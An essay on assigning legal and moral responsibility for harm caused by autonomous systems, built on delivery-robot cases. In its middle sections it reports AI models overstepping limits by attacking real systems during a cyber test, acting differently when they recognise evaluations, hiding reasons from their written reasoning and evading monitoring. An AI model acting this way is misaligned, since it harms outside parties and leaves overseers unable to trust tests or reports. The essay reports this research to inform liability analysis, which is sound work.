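# Assigning responsibility for autonomous system failures under opacity, unforeseen situations and emergent behaviour

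## What has to be shown before someone is responsible for a machine's failure

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a human approving each one. Self-driving cars fit the description, and so do software agents that plan a holiday and then book it. When such a system hurts somebody, philosophers, lawyers and engineers have to work out which person or firm, if any, should answer for the harm. The machine has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. The search has to be for a human being or a company somewhere behind it, as the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) explains. (The Commission reviews the law of England and Wales.)

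Holding a person or firm responsible usually requires showing that the harm was foreseeable and that something they did or failed to do caused it. Three things can make this difficult. People may be unable to tell how the model reached its output, the system may have met conditions its designers never considered, or the failure may have come from the interaction of parts that each worked as intended. These problems affect foreseeability and causation differently, so they should not all be grouped under "complexity".

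### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome, in the sense of deserving praise or blame, only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) traces both conditions to Aristotle. It takes control to mean that the action reflects what the person intended, so helping to cause the outcome is not enough. If a robot swerves and breaks someone's leg, an engineer who wrote part of its software helped cause the injury but may have had no control over it in this sense.

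The knowledge requirement is harder to specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case in which John presses a wall button and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. Most philosophers think he loses that excuse if his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he threw away the operating booklet unread or didn't read a sign above the button. A firm that sells a robot without ever testing it near pedestrians is at fault for its ignorance in much the same way.

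Philosophers disagree about how much a person must have foreseen to be responsible for a harm. Some say the person must have believed that this specific kind of event might follow, such as a broken arm from a fall. Others think it is enough to have believed that someone might get hurt. The first standard will often excuse the makers of machines that learn, since they can seldom describe a failure before it happens. They will hardly ever have an excuse under the second, since everybody knows that a heavy moving object can hit people.

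### Factual cause, legal cause and foreseeability

Lawyers use the same two ideas in a more technical form. The most common basis for a claim in English-speaking countries is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached that duty, and caused the harm by doing so. Lawyers then divide causation into two parts.

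A factual cause, also called a but-for cause, is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. In an English civil case, the claimant has to show that the victim would probably not have suffered the harm but for the defendant's conduct. Most civil law countries in Europe traditionally demand something close to certainty, according to *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. The test concerns a person's conduct, even when a machine did the damage. A video showing the robot running into the claimant proves that the robot caused the injury, but not that the injury would have been avoided if the maker had trained or tested the robot with proper care.

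Almost any event has many factual causes, so courts need a way to narrow them down. A legal cause, or proximate cause, is a factual cause close enough to the harm for the law to attach liability to it. There is no precise test for this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists the formulas that courts use: the cause must not be remote, the route from act to harm must not be freakish, the connection must not be a coincidence, and the harm must not have been unforeseeable. Decided cases show that these formulas differ in meaning, though judges often use them interchangeably. A defendant can also argue that something unconnected intervened and broke the chain of causation, and the Law Commission expects some defendants to argue that the system's own unpredicted output did so.

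Foreseeability is the most important of these formulas here. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have expected that kind of harm. The Law Commission applies this test to a hypothetical household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The makers had tested the robot thoroughly and followed every standard, and it had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of trials. Nobody can find out why it injured the infant. It may have mistaken the infant for rubbish, or calculated that the house would stay cleaner without the infant. The makers will say that they could not have foreseen the injury.

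The makers would probably lose the argument that the harm was unforeseeable. In negligence, even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the exact mechanism need not be. It is foreseeable that a robot sharing a floor with an infant might hurt the infant, even if no one could foresee how. But the makers can still win if they took all reasonable precautions, because then they breached no duty, and negligence requires a breach. The Commission then raises the worry that with AI, "unexpected outcomes are expected", which seems to me the important one for everything that follows.

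If so, every harm such a machine does is foreseeable in the broad sense, and foreseeability no longer separates the careless maker from the careful one. Responsibility then depends more on what precautions were reasonable and on factual cause. English lawyers also appear to see causation as a difficulty. In July 2026 a government-sponsored expert statement found the common law well placed to deal with harm from AI, but the Law Gazette reported that its drafters warned of "liability gaps" over proving causation when autonomous systems make the decisions.

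### Where moral and legal responsibility part

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) observe in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* that moral and legal responsibility overlap most in criminal law, where a defendant who was not morally at fault tends to escape liability. They overlap less in civil law. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm caused by a van driver's careless driving even if the employer did nothing wrong. Strict liability, which in the European Union covers the makers of defective products, requires no proof that anyone was careless.

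An employer that replaces a van driver with a robot is less likely to be liable for an accident. Vicarious liability depends on a legal wrong by an employee, and a robot cannot commit one. Burton and colleagues conclude that the injured person loses the easier of two claims against the business. The harder claim is that the business itself chose, maintained or monitored the robot carelessly, but a business that followed the manufacturer's guidance will rarely be at fault. So the injured person may bear a loss that the employer would have borne if a person had been driving.

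Someone can also be to blame without being liable. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies points out that a claimant who cannot prove causation loses the case, even where the defendant's negligence is evident.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to assume responsibility for them, so blaming the maker or the operator would offend our sense of justice. More generally, a responsibility gap arises when someone ought to be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

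Philosophers still dispute whether such responsibility gaps exist. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and counts knowledge of the relevant facts as part of control. In one of Matthias's examples, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops round the apartment and injures a small child. This example combines several obstacles to holding the maker responsible. The maker may be unable to interpret what the pet has learned, and never saw the home where it learned it. We need cases that isolate each obstacle to tell which condition for responsibility it defeats.

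### One delivery robot, three failures

Take a robot that carries parcels along the pavement and injures a pedestrian.

On a clear afternoon, the robot drives into a woman in an ordinary coat. Its vision model, which picks out people in the camera picture, did not detect her. The engineers have the recording and every number inside the model but cannot explain why the model missed her. Burton and colleagues describe how such a failure might look from outside. A classifier assigns an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian. In the next frame, which a human could not tell from the last, it assigns 26% to a person and 67% to a road sign.

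This is opacity, which means that people cannot follow how a model gets from input to output, even with full access to it. Opacity is different from secrecy. The developers of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, kept its method as a trade secret. A judge could in principle order them to reveal it, but such an order would not make the vision model any easier to understand.

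The harm was foreseeable, for the reason the Law Commission gives about the infant. The claimant's difficulty is proving factual cause. Even if she shows that the maker used too few training pictures, she still has to show that the robot would have detected her if it had been trained on more, and nobody can tell that by inspecting the model.

**The power cut.** The robot is programmed to cross when the pedestrian signal is green and to stop where it is if it loses sight of the signal while crossing. A power cut puts out the signals and the street lamps as the robot is leaving the road. It stops across the dropped kerb, and a man trips over it in the dark. The engineers can read every line of the software, and they find the cause in an hour.

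The obstacle here is an unforeseen situation, a state of the surroundings that the designers did not consider when they specified, trained or tested the system. Causation is fairly easy to show, because a rule for dead signals would have prevented the man's fall. The argument will be about foreseeability, which depends on what a reasonable maker could have expected. Cities do have power cuts, so the designers' testimony that they never thought of one does not settle the matter. The maker may reply that it sold the robot only for streets with working signals. Engineers call such limits the operating conditions, which are the places, weather, tasks and users for which a maker declares a system fit. That reply raises the question of what the robot should do when those conditions lapse while it is out on the street.

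**The two yielding rules.** The robot meets another firm's robot head on, while a pedestrian walks between them and the kerb. The first robot's rule is to give way by moving to its right, and the other's is to move to its left. Since they face each other, both move towards the kerb, are still blocked, and move again. After a few moves the pedestrian has no pavement left and falls into the road. Two robots with the same rule, whichever it was, would have passed each other.

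Emergent behaviour comes from the interaction of a system's parts and is not found in any part alone. Here both rules are readable, and both makers had planned for everyday meetings between two robots. Under the but-for test, both rules were factual causes. That does not help the claimant much, because each rule is sensible by itself and there is no obvious carelessness. Neither maker could have predicted the shuffle towards the kerb without knowing the other's rule.

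One could object that the other firm's robot is part of the surroundings, and that its habit of moving left was a situation the first maker failed to consider. That is a fair description from the first maker's side. Whether the failure counts as an unforeseen situation or emergent behaviour depends partly on where one draws the system's boundary, and a court that has both makers before it will probably draw it around both robots.

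### Earlier ways of dividing the problem

Burton and colleagues trace three gaps to the same three root causes: the complexity and unpredictability of the operating domain, the complexity and unpredictability of the system itself, and the increasing transfer of decisions from people to the system. The first gap, which they call the semantic gap, is between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to write down in its specification. The other two are gaps in moral responsibility and in liability.

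The operating domain corresponds closely to unforeseen situations. The transfer of decisions is better seen as the background to all three challenges than as an alternative to them. If a person had approved each of the robot's moves, a court could examine that person's knowledge and control.

Burton and colleagues use "the system itself" to cover both a car's many kinds of sensor, whose readings the software has to merge into one picture of the street, and its learned algorithms. When they turn to moral responsibility, they say the system's complexity makes its decisions largely unexplainable, even to experts. The same label thus covers a fault in how understandable parts fit together and a fault inside a single opaque part. Combining the two does little harm for their purpose, since either makes a complete specification hard to write, but it matters more for assigning responsibility.

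The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies has a longer list: complexity, opacity, openness (the system depends on updates and outside connections after sale), autonomy, predictability, data-drivenness (the system relies on outside information that may be wrong or missing) and vulnerability to attack. Listing opacity separately is an advance. But "complexity" still mixes an autonomous car's interactions with other cars, roads and cloud services with the internal complexity of its algorithms. The other entries are mostly sources of failure or reasons why several firms share control. For instance, a bad update can cause any of the three robot accidents.

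Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Porter and colleagues use "emergent behaviour" for new behaviour that a system picks up through its own learning. The robot pet's gallop would count in their sense, but in the sense used here it would count only if it came from parts interacting.

Separating these problems helps show what each claimant needs. Suppose researchers could translate everything inside a vision model into plain English. The woman in the ordinary coat could then learn why the robot failed to detect her, and perhaps whether more training pictures would have saved her. The translation would not help the pedestrian who fell off the kerb, because both robots' yielding rules were already in plain English. That pedestrian needs evidence about who could have tested the two robots together, and whether anyone had a duty to. If the makers agreed on a common rule for giving way,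 that would prevent the accident at the kerb but would not make the vision model any easier to understand.

| Challenge | Delivery robot | Foreseeability | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The vision model misses a pedestrian | Mostly survives: the kind of harm is obvious, though nobody can say when it will happen | Hit hardest: nobody can read off whether more care would have prevented the injury |
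| Unforeseen situation | A power cut strands the robot on a dark kerb | Hit hardest: the dispute is over what a reasonable maker would have considered | Mostly survives: engineers can trace the injury to a missing rule |
| Emergent behaviour | Two yielding rules force a pedestrian into the road | Weakened: each maker knew only its own rule | Both makers' rules are factual causes, but neither rule was faulty alone |

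## What can be predicted and proved about an opaque model

Suppose the maker of the delivery robot that drove into the woman in the ordinary coat gives her lawyers everything it has: the vision model, the training pictures, the engineers' emails and the recording of the accident. Suppose it also pays for whichever expert she chooses. That would remove some of what people call opacity, but it would leave the part that separates learned models from ordinary software.

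### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). A company may hide its method to protect a trade secret. A reader may lack the training to follow code. Or the model may have learned its task in a way that does not fit human reasoning. Training adjusts a huge number of numerical weights until the model gives the right answers, and no single weight has to represent anything a person would call a reason.

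Full disclosure ends the secrecy, and a paid expert witness can make up for a lack of technical training, but neither helps much when a system is opaque because of its scale. Even a system's creators may be unable to tell how its code, weights and training data combine to form a decision, as Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues point out in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022).

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that some models are opaque only in practice. A competent person could follow each step, but there are too many to review, and developers who retrain every few weeks replace the model before a reviewer has finished. Other models are opaque in principle, because nobody knows what the intermediate steps mean. Wood and Rebera think that virtually every model trained on a large dataset is opaque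 in both ways. A bigger budget might help a claimant review more steps, but it would not help with steps that no scientist can interpret.

Some weights would also mislead an expert who tried to read them as a programmer reads code. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines this problem. Even after researchers have broken a network into parts that each make sense, a large weight can connect two parts that never interact when the model processes real text. The expert would naturally mistake that connection for one of the reasons for the model's behaviour, when it is irrelevant to that behaviour or even harms it.

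The maker may have been able to use a readable model instead. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe a well-known trade-off in which more accurate models are harder to interpret. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), denied that this trade-off holds in general, especially for tables of meaningful entries, such as a person's age and number of past arrests. If Rudin is right, a court could fairly ask a probation service why it chose an opaque model. The woman in the ordinary coat probably can't use this argument, because no readable model finds people in camera pictures as well as the opaque ones do.

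### A foreseeable rate and an unforeseeable accident

People can often predict how frequently a model will fail without being able to read it. Say the maker tests the robot on 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and it detects every one of them. Let *p* be the chance that it misses a pedestrian in a single encounter. If the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no misses at all is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three: after *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.)

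Here the bound is 0.03%, which means that a robot that misses more than 0.03% of pedestrians would have had less than one chance in twenty of passing the tests. The true rate may be far lower. But if the maker sells enough robots for a million encounters with pedestrians, the perfect test record is compatible with about 300 misses. The maker would need three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one miss in a million.

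The maker can foresee that its robots may miss hundreds of people, though not which people or when. That is usually enough for foreseeability in negligence, which concerns the kind of harm. The failure rate matters more to the argument about precautions. A maker that cannot rule out 300 misses has a reason to lower the robot's speed or fit a bumper that stops it on contact. A maker that ran only 100 tests cannot rule out a failure rate of 3%, and we can tell that 100 tests were too few without seeing inside the model. Wood and Rebera similarly argue that users may be negligent in deploying an unpredictable system if they can foresee that its unpredictability will lead to danger.

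The calculation depends on the tests resembling real use. A robot may meet conditions its maker never tested, and models with similar test scores may perform differently in those conditions. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained groups of image models. Within each group, the models differed only in the random numbers from which training began. They scored almost identically on ordinary test pictures but differed on harder ones. Models for diagnosing eye disease, for example, varied in how well they handled photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. A maker that looks only at the ordinary score can't tell whether its model is one of those that do worse on harder pictures.

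Language models pose a further difficulty because, unlike a robot's vision model, they can detect signs that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

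A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure that Anthropic published for the same model. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. This happened in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated the direction or size of the effect on those choices. Without those estimates, 10,000 tests without a failure put a bound on how often the model fails in tests, but nobody knows how much higher the rate is in use.

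Developers can reduce the problem by testing on copies of real conversations, which measures misbehaviour more accurately, according to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier*. If a developer's own measurements show that the model often recognises tests, a clean test record does little to excuse the developer's failure to foresee misbehaviour.

### Rerunning the accident

A failure rate cannot tell the woman whether better care would have saved her. She needs to know what the robot would have done if the maker had acted differently, and the most direct way to find out is a replay test:

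1. Recover the log, including the sensor readings, the exact version of the model and its settings.
2. Run the same input through the same model and check that it fails again.
3. Change one factor and run it again.
4. Compare the outputs.

Nobody has to understand the model for this to work. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe a hypothetical cleaning robot that hits a colourful baby stroller parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours. One possible cause is a software update in which the supplier, to reduce false alarms, raised the confidence the vision system needed to treat something as an obstacle. Investigators could run the recorded images through the system with the old setting. If the robot would then have stopped for the stroller, the update was a factual cause of the collision.

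The changed factor has to be something the defendant did or failed to do. If investigators brighten the recorded pictures and the robot stops, they have learned that the light mattered, but the supplier didn't control the light. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect defendants to offer such evidence, showing that the same robot behaves correctly in a scene that differs only slightly in lighting. This evidence seems weaker than it sounds. It suggests that the failure is rare, which is relevant to how careful the supplier was, but it doesn't show whether the old setting would have prevented the collision. A claimant could even cite it as evidence that the model is unstable.

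Replaying a language-model agent is harder, as one investigation shows. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then rebuilt the exercise in simulation for their *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model again frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, gave invalid grounds for this, and attacked them.

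Nine failures in 43 runs is a rate of about 21%. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions. An investigator who reran the exercise once would have had a roughly four in five chance of seeing no failure, and would have needed 13 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A single clean rerun is therefore very weak evidence for the defendant.

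When outputs are random, investigators have to compare rates. Suppose a firm removed a warning from the instructions of an agent that books travel, and the agent makes a ruinous purchase in 20 of 100 reruns without the warning but in only 5 of 100 with it. The warning would then have prevented at least 15 of every 20 such purchases, or 75%, so the purchase in dispute probably would not have happened without the removal. If the rate with the warning were 12 in 100, that minimum would fall to 40%. The firm would still have raised the risk by two-thirds, but the claimant would not have shown on those numbers that the removal probably caused the loss.

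A model that responds to signs of testing can also respond to signs of a replay. After the July incident, both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. To prove causation, a claimant might argue that the newer training was a precaution that would have prevented the harm. The comparison doesn't support that argument if the newer models behaved better only because they recognised the test.

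Investigators also need the log. Some models carry an internal state from one moment to the next, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times. A recording of the camera pictures without that state may not reproduce the failure. Even firms that keep good records can overlook what is in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four occasions on which Claude models got into outsiders' real computer systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of transcripts. The company discovered the fourth incident, from January, only after coming across that set in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which a first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no further incident as serious.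 A victim without access to the developer's records cannot run such a search and must depend on the developer or a court order.

The hardest mistakes to prove are those alleged to lie in training. The woman in the ordinary coat says that the maker used too few pictures of people dressed like her. No setting in the finished model corresponds to "more pictures", so investigators would have to train it again. One retrained model would not be enough, because D'Amour and colleagues found that models that differ only in their random starting numbers can behave differently. For a persuasive test, investigators might train twenty models with the extra pictures and twenty without, and count how many in each group detect her in the recording. That may be affordable for a small vision model. For a leading language model, even one retraining would cost more than almost any claim is worth.

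### What a model writes about its own reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Investigators could read this reasoning to see why a model acted as it did, but only if it matches what drove the answer. Researchers test this by rerunning the model with one factor changed that ought not to matter, then checking whether the written reasoning mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave two early models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In some versions, they reordered the answer options in the examples so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on the new questions, and biases of this kind cut accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. The researchers reviewed 426 of the models' explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned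 the pattern. The others argued for the wrong answer on its supposed merits.

Those models had no special training in reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two that did. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained a model in settings that rewarded it for following a planted clue to a wrong answer. It learned to use the clue more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings its reasoning mentioned the clue less than 2% of the time.

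Multiple-choice questions are very different from accidents, and both sets of models are now old. The July investigation suggests that the problem also occurs in newer models and with more serious conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. An investigator who relied on either the written reasoning or the later answers could badly misjudge what produced the attack.

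Newer models can also do more without writing anything down. In an AISI study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote no steps and still solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. (The figures come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.) AISI researchers had expected this kind of change. In May 2026 *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that the means of auditing models and investigating incidents would probably erode unless developers intervened. By December Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues were reporting in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties they tracked were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

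Written reasoning is still useful because it gives investigators a claim to check, but it doesn't prove why the agent acted. If the travel agent wrote that it bought the tickets because of a line in a customer's email, investigators can delete the line and rerun the booking to see whether the agent still buys them.

### What researchers could see inside models in late 2026

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network computes by examining its insides. Its most ambitious goal was to reverse-engineer whole models, but by late 2026 two of the leading teams had moved away from it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explained the change at Google DeepMind, which came first. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work that can help with safety immediately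 or within about 18 months.

Lindsey explains that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers increasingly need to investigate the root causes of particular incidents. These investigations often depend on identifying which features of the situation drove the model's decision, a question close to the concerns of a court. Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but they have had more success translating its internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases monitors for deployed models on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

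*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of these tools, the natural language autoencoder. It turns activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes an input, into descriptions in ordinary language. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it revealed awareness of testing that the model had not written down. The tool's training is unsupervised, meaning that nobody supplied correct descriptions for it to learn from, so an expert witness who relied on its descriptions would need some independent reason to believe them.

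Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that networks are not so tangled and that researchers misread the early evidence. In an old and much-studied vision model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata finds that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

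That is promising for the woman in the ordinary coat, whose case involves a vision model. An expert might be able to say that the neurons for "person" stayed inactive because others had responded to a pattern in the wall behind her. She would then know why the robot failed to detect her, but to win in negligence she would also have to show that a careful maker would have trained a model without that weakness. That would again require retraining the model. The explanation would still help a good deal, because experts could use it to decide which pictures to add to the training data.

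### Intent, knowledge and the burden of proof

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Yavar Bathaee, 2018) makes the best-known argument that opacity undermines legal tests. Many legal rules depend on why someone acted. US law, for example, prohibits placing an order on certain markets while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept. A program trained only to make money may learn to place and cancel orders in this pattern, which harms the market as much as if a human trader had planned it. But the person who trained the program didn't intend the pattern, the program has no intent that the law recognises, and nobody can inspect it to find out why it placed the orders.

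Bathaee thinks tests for causation fail in a similar way. The makers of an opaque model may not be able to foresee what solution it will find, so the foreseeability test for legal cause breaks down. Other rules require a claimant to show that a statement or a fact influenced a decision, which nobody can show if the basis of the decision is hidden. Bathaee distinguishes weak black boxes, where experts can estimate which inputs matter most, from strong ones, where they can't. He proposes a sliding scale, in which courts would keep the usual tests for systems that are transparent and closely supervised by people, and relax them as systems become more opaque and autonomous.

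Bathaee's argument about intent seems stronger than the one about foreseeability, because negligence doesn't require a maker to foresee the exact mechanism of a harm. The foreseeability argument is stronger for a kind of harm that nobody had in mind, such as a new way of manipulating a market. It also overlooks the replay test, which can sometimes establish a factual cause without examining the model's internals.

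*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal, shows one way a court can assess knowledge when a machine acts. Both sides traded cryptocurrency by computer program. Maxime Boonen, who wrote most of B2C2's software, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case the program had too little market information to calculate a sensible price. An oversight by Quoine, which ran the exchange, stopped the company's own pricing program and left the market illiquid. The exchange's software then force-closed two customers' positions, and B2C2's program sold them ether at around the fallback price, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

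Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake and that B2C2 could not enforce them if it knew this. But no human at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened. The majority therefore looked at what Boonen knew when writing the program and up to the time of the trades. Boonen had not set the price believing that only someone making a mistake would accept it, so the defence failed and Quoine was liable for breach of contract. Jonathan Mance dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

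The decision shows that a court can judge an automated act by the state of mind of the person behind it. It is only a limited answer to Bathaee, because Boonen's program was deterministic and anyone could read the fallback price in the code. The trial judge had pointed this out and left open how the law should treat software that could be said to have a mind of its own. A court applying the majority's approach to a learned model would probably look at the developers' test results, incident reports and complaints, all of which people can read. Developers who had ignored a warning would then be likely to lose, but those who honestly did not know of a problem would win, as B2C2 did, which is the outcome Bathaee worries about.

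Who can prove what is a more pressing question for injured people than intent. Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined this question using three imagined accidents, involving the cleaning robot, a delivery drone and a school robot. They deliberately made the claimant's task easier by assuming that the defendant cooperates and that an expert has the documents and logs.

Even so, the expert can only partly establish what happened. In the stroller case, the expert may find that the stroller is missing from the robot's list of detected objects, which suggests that the vision system failed. Other explanations are harder to exclude. Vandals might have put stickers on the banner to confuse the model, or the stroller, left without its brake on, might have rolled into the robot.

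A delivery drone might fail to abort its landing when a child runs towards it. If the drone has separate systems for detection, planning and control, an expert investigating the accident can follow the child's position from one system to the next and find where the error occurred. If a single model turns camera images directly into rotor commands, there is no list of detected objects to check, and the expert may find only correlations. The manufacturer's choice of design determines how much anyone can prove after an accident, and the manufacturer can foresee this when choosing.

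The school robot, which helps autistic children with social skills, injures a child in two scenarios. In one, its vision system fails to perceive a child with darker skin. Fernández Llorca and colleagues doubt that even an expert could establish clear causation, but testing the robot many times could help. If it misses children with darker skin far more often than others under the same conditions, a claimant has good evidence of a flaw, and the difference between the rates gives some idea of how likely the flaw is to have caused this injury. Such testing would help much less in their last scenario, in which a child becomes dependent on a robot that has adapted to that child alone.

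The three cases are thought experiments by researchers, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and no judge has ruled on them. They support the fairly limited conclusion that claimants need access to the logs but that this access is often not enough. Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should lighten the burden of proof on victims, but do not settle how.

### Human minds and medicines are opaque too

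One could object that the law has always coped with opaque causes. No neuroscientist can say why a tired driver failed to notice a cyclist, and people's own explanations are unreliable. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when explaining the choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Their behaviour closely resembles that of the models that drifted towards answer (A). Similarly, doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain.

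The comparison with medicines is right about foreseeability. Regulators approve a drug because trials show how often it helps and harms, and a manufacturer that knows the rate of a side effect can't call that effect unforeseeable. The comparison is less reassuring about causation, since patients often struggle to prove that a drug caused their own illness. Models are easier to investigate in one respect, because an investigator can rerun a model with one factor changed but can't repeat a patient's treatment in the same way. But a developer may have replaced the model several times before a case reaches court, whereas a drug keeps its formula for years.

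A model's opacity can matter to a negligence claim in a way that a human driver's does not. When a van driver hits a cyclist, the court asks whether a careful driver would have braked. It doesn't have to find out why this driver didn't, because the careless driving is itself the breach of duty. With a robot, the claimant has to look further back, to the people who trained and tested it, and ask whether more careful training would have produced a robot that stopped. The claimant's case may therefore depend on how the opaque model works.

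## Situations the designers did not anticipate

A man who trips over a delivery robot during a power cut has to show that a reasonable maker would have planned for power cuts. The maker will answer that no designer can anticipate every situation.

### Why designers cannot list every situation

The maker is right that its designers could not have checked every situation in advance. Suppose designers could describe a street completely by answering 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is raining and whether the street lamps work. Forty questions allow 2^40 combinations of answers, or about a trillion. A team that checked one combination every second would need about 35,000 years. Real streets need far more than 40 questions, and the designers will not have thought of all of them.

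Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, describe several ways in which designers can be uncertain. They may know roughly how often something happens, such as rain. They may be able to describe a situation, such as a protest march that fills the pavement, but have no figures for how likely it is. Or their picture of the street may leave something out without their knowing it. Burton and McDermid call this last kind ontological uncertainty, commonly known as "unknown unknowns", and think resolving it takes measures from outside the system. The robot's maker, for instance, might have learned about power cuts from the electricity company or the city's emergency planners.

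Designers usually handle unanticipated situations by writing general rules. "If you lose sight of the signal, stop" covers power cuts, broken bulbs and badly parked lorries, whether or not the designers thought of them. But a general rule can be wrong for some of the situations it covers, and the man fell because the robot followed this one.

### Operating conditions

Makers can also reduce the number of situations by declaring narrower operating conditions, which engineers in the car industry call the operational design domain. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) publishes a description of the domain for each company that it allows to run driverless cars, as Waymo (2026) mentions in a filing to the state's utilities regulator. (Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas.)

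A company can change where and when its cars drive much faster than it can change the cars themselves. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but drove on at reduced speed. Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, that on the same day it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This made the cars less likely to meet floodwater but no better at handling it. Waymo then recalled all 3,791 affected vehicles while it developed a permanent fix.

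A restriction like this protects people only if somebody can tell when the conditions no longer hold. Forecasts give some notice of heavy rain, but a power cut usually comes without warning. A robot sold only for streets with working signals can be halfway across the road when they fail, so its maker has to decide in advance what it will do if that happens.

A minimal risk condition is the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition in the industry standard should set a minimum requirement, so that stopping just anywhere doesn't qualify. The same standard grades vehicles by how much they depend on people. A level 4 car handles failures without human help, while a level 3 car needs a person ready to take over. Smith thinks a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a live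 traffic lane, where a human driver would not, to wait for remote help.
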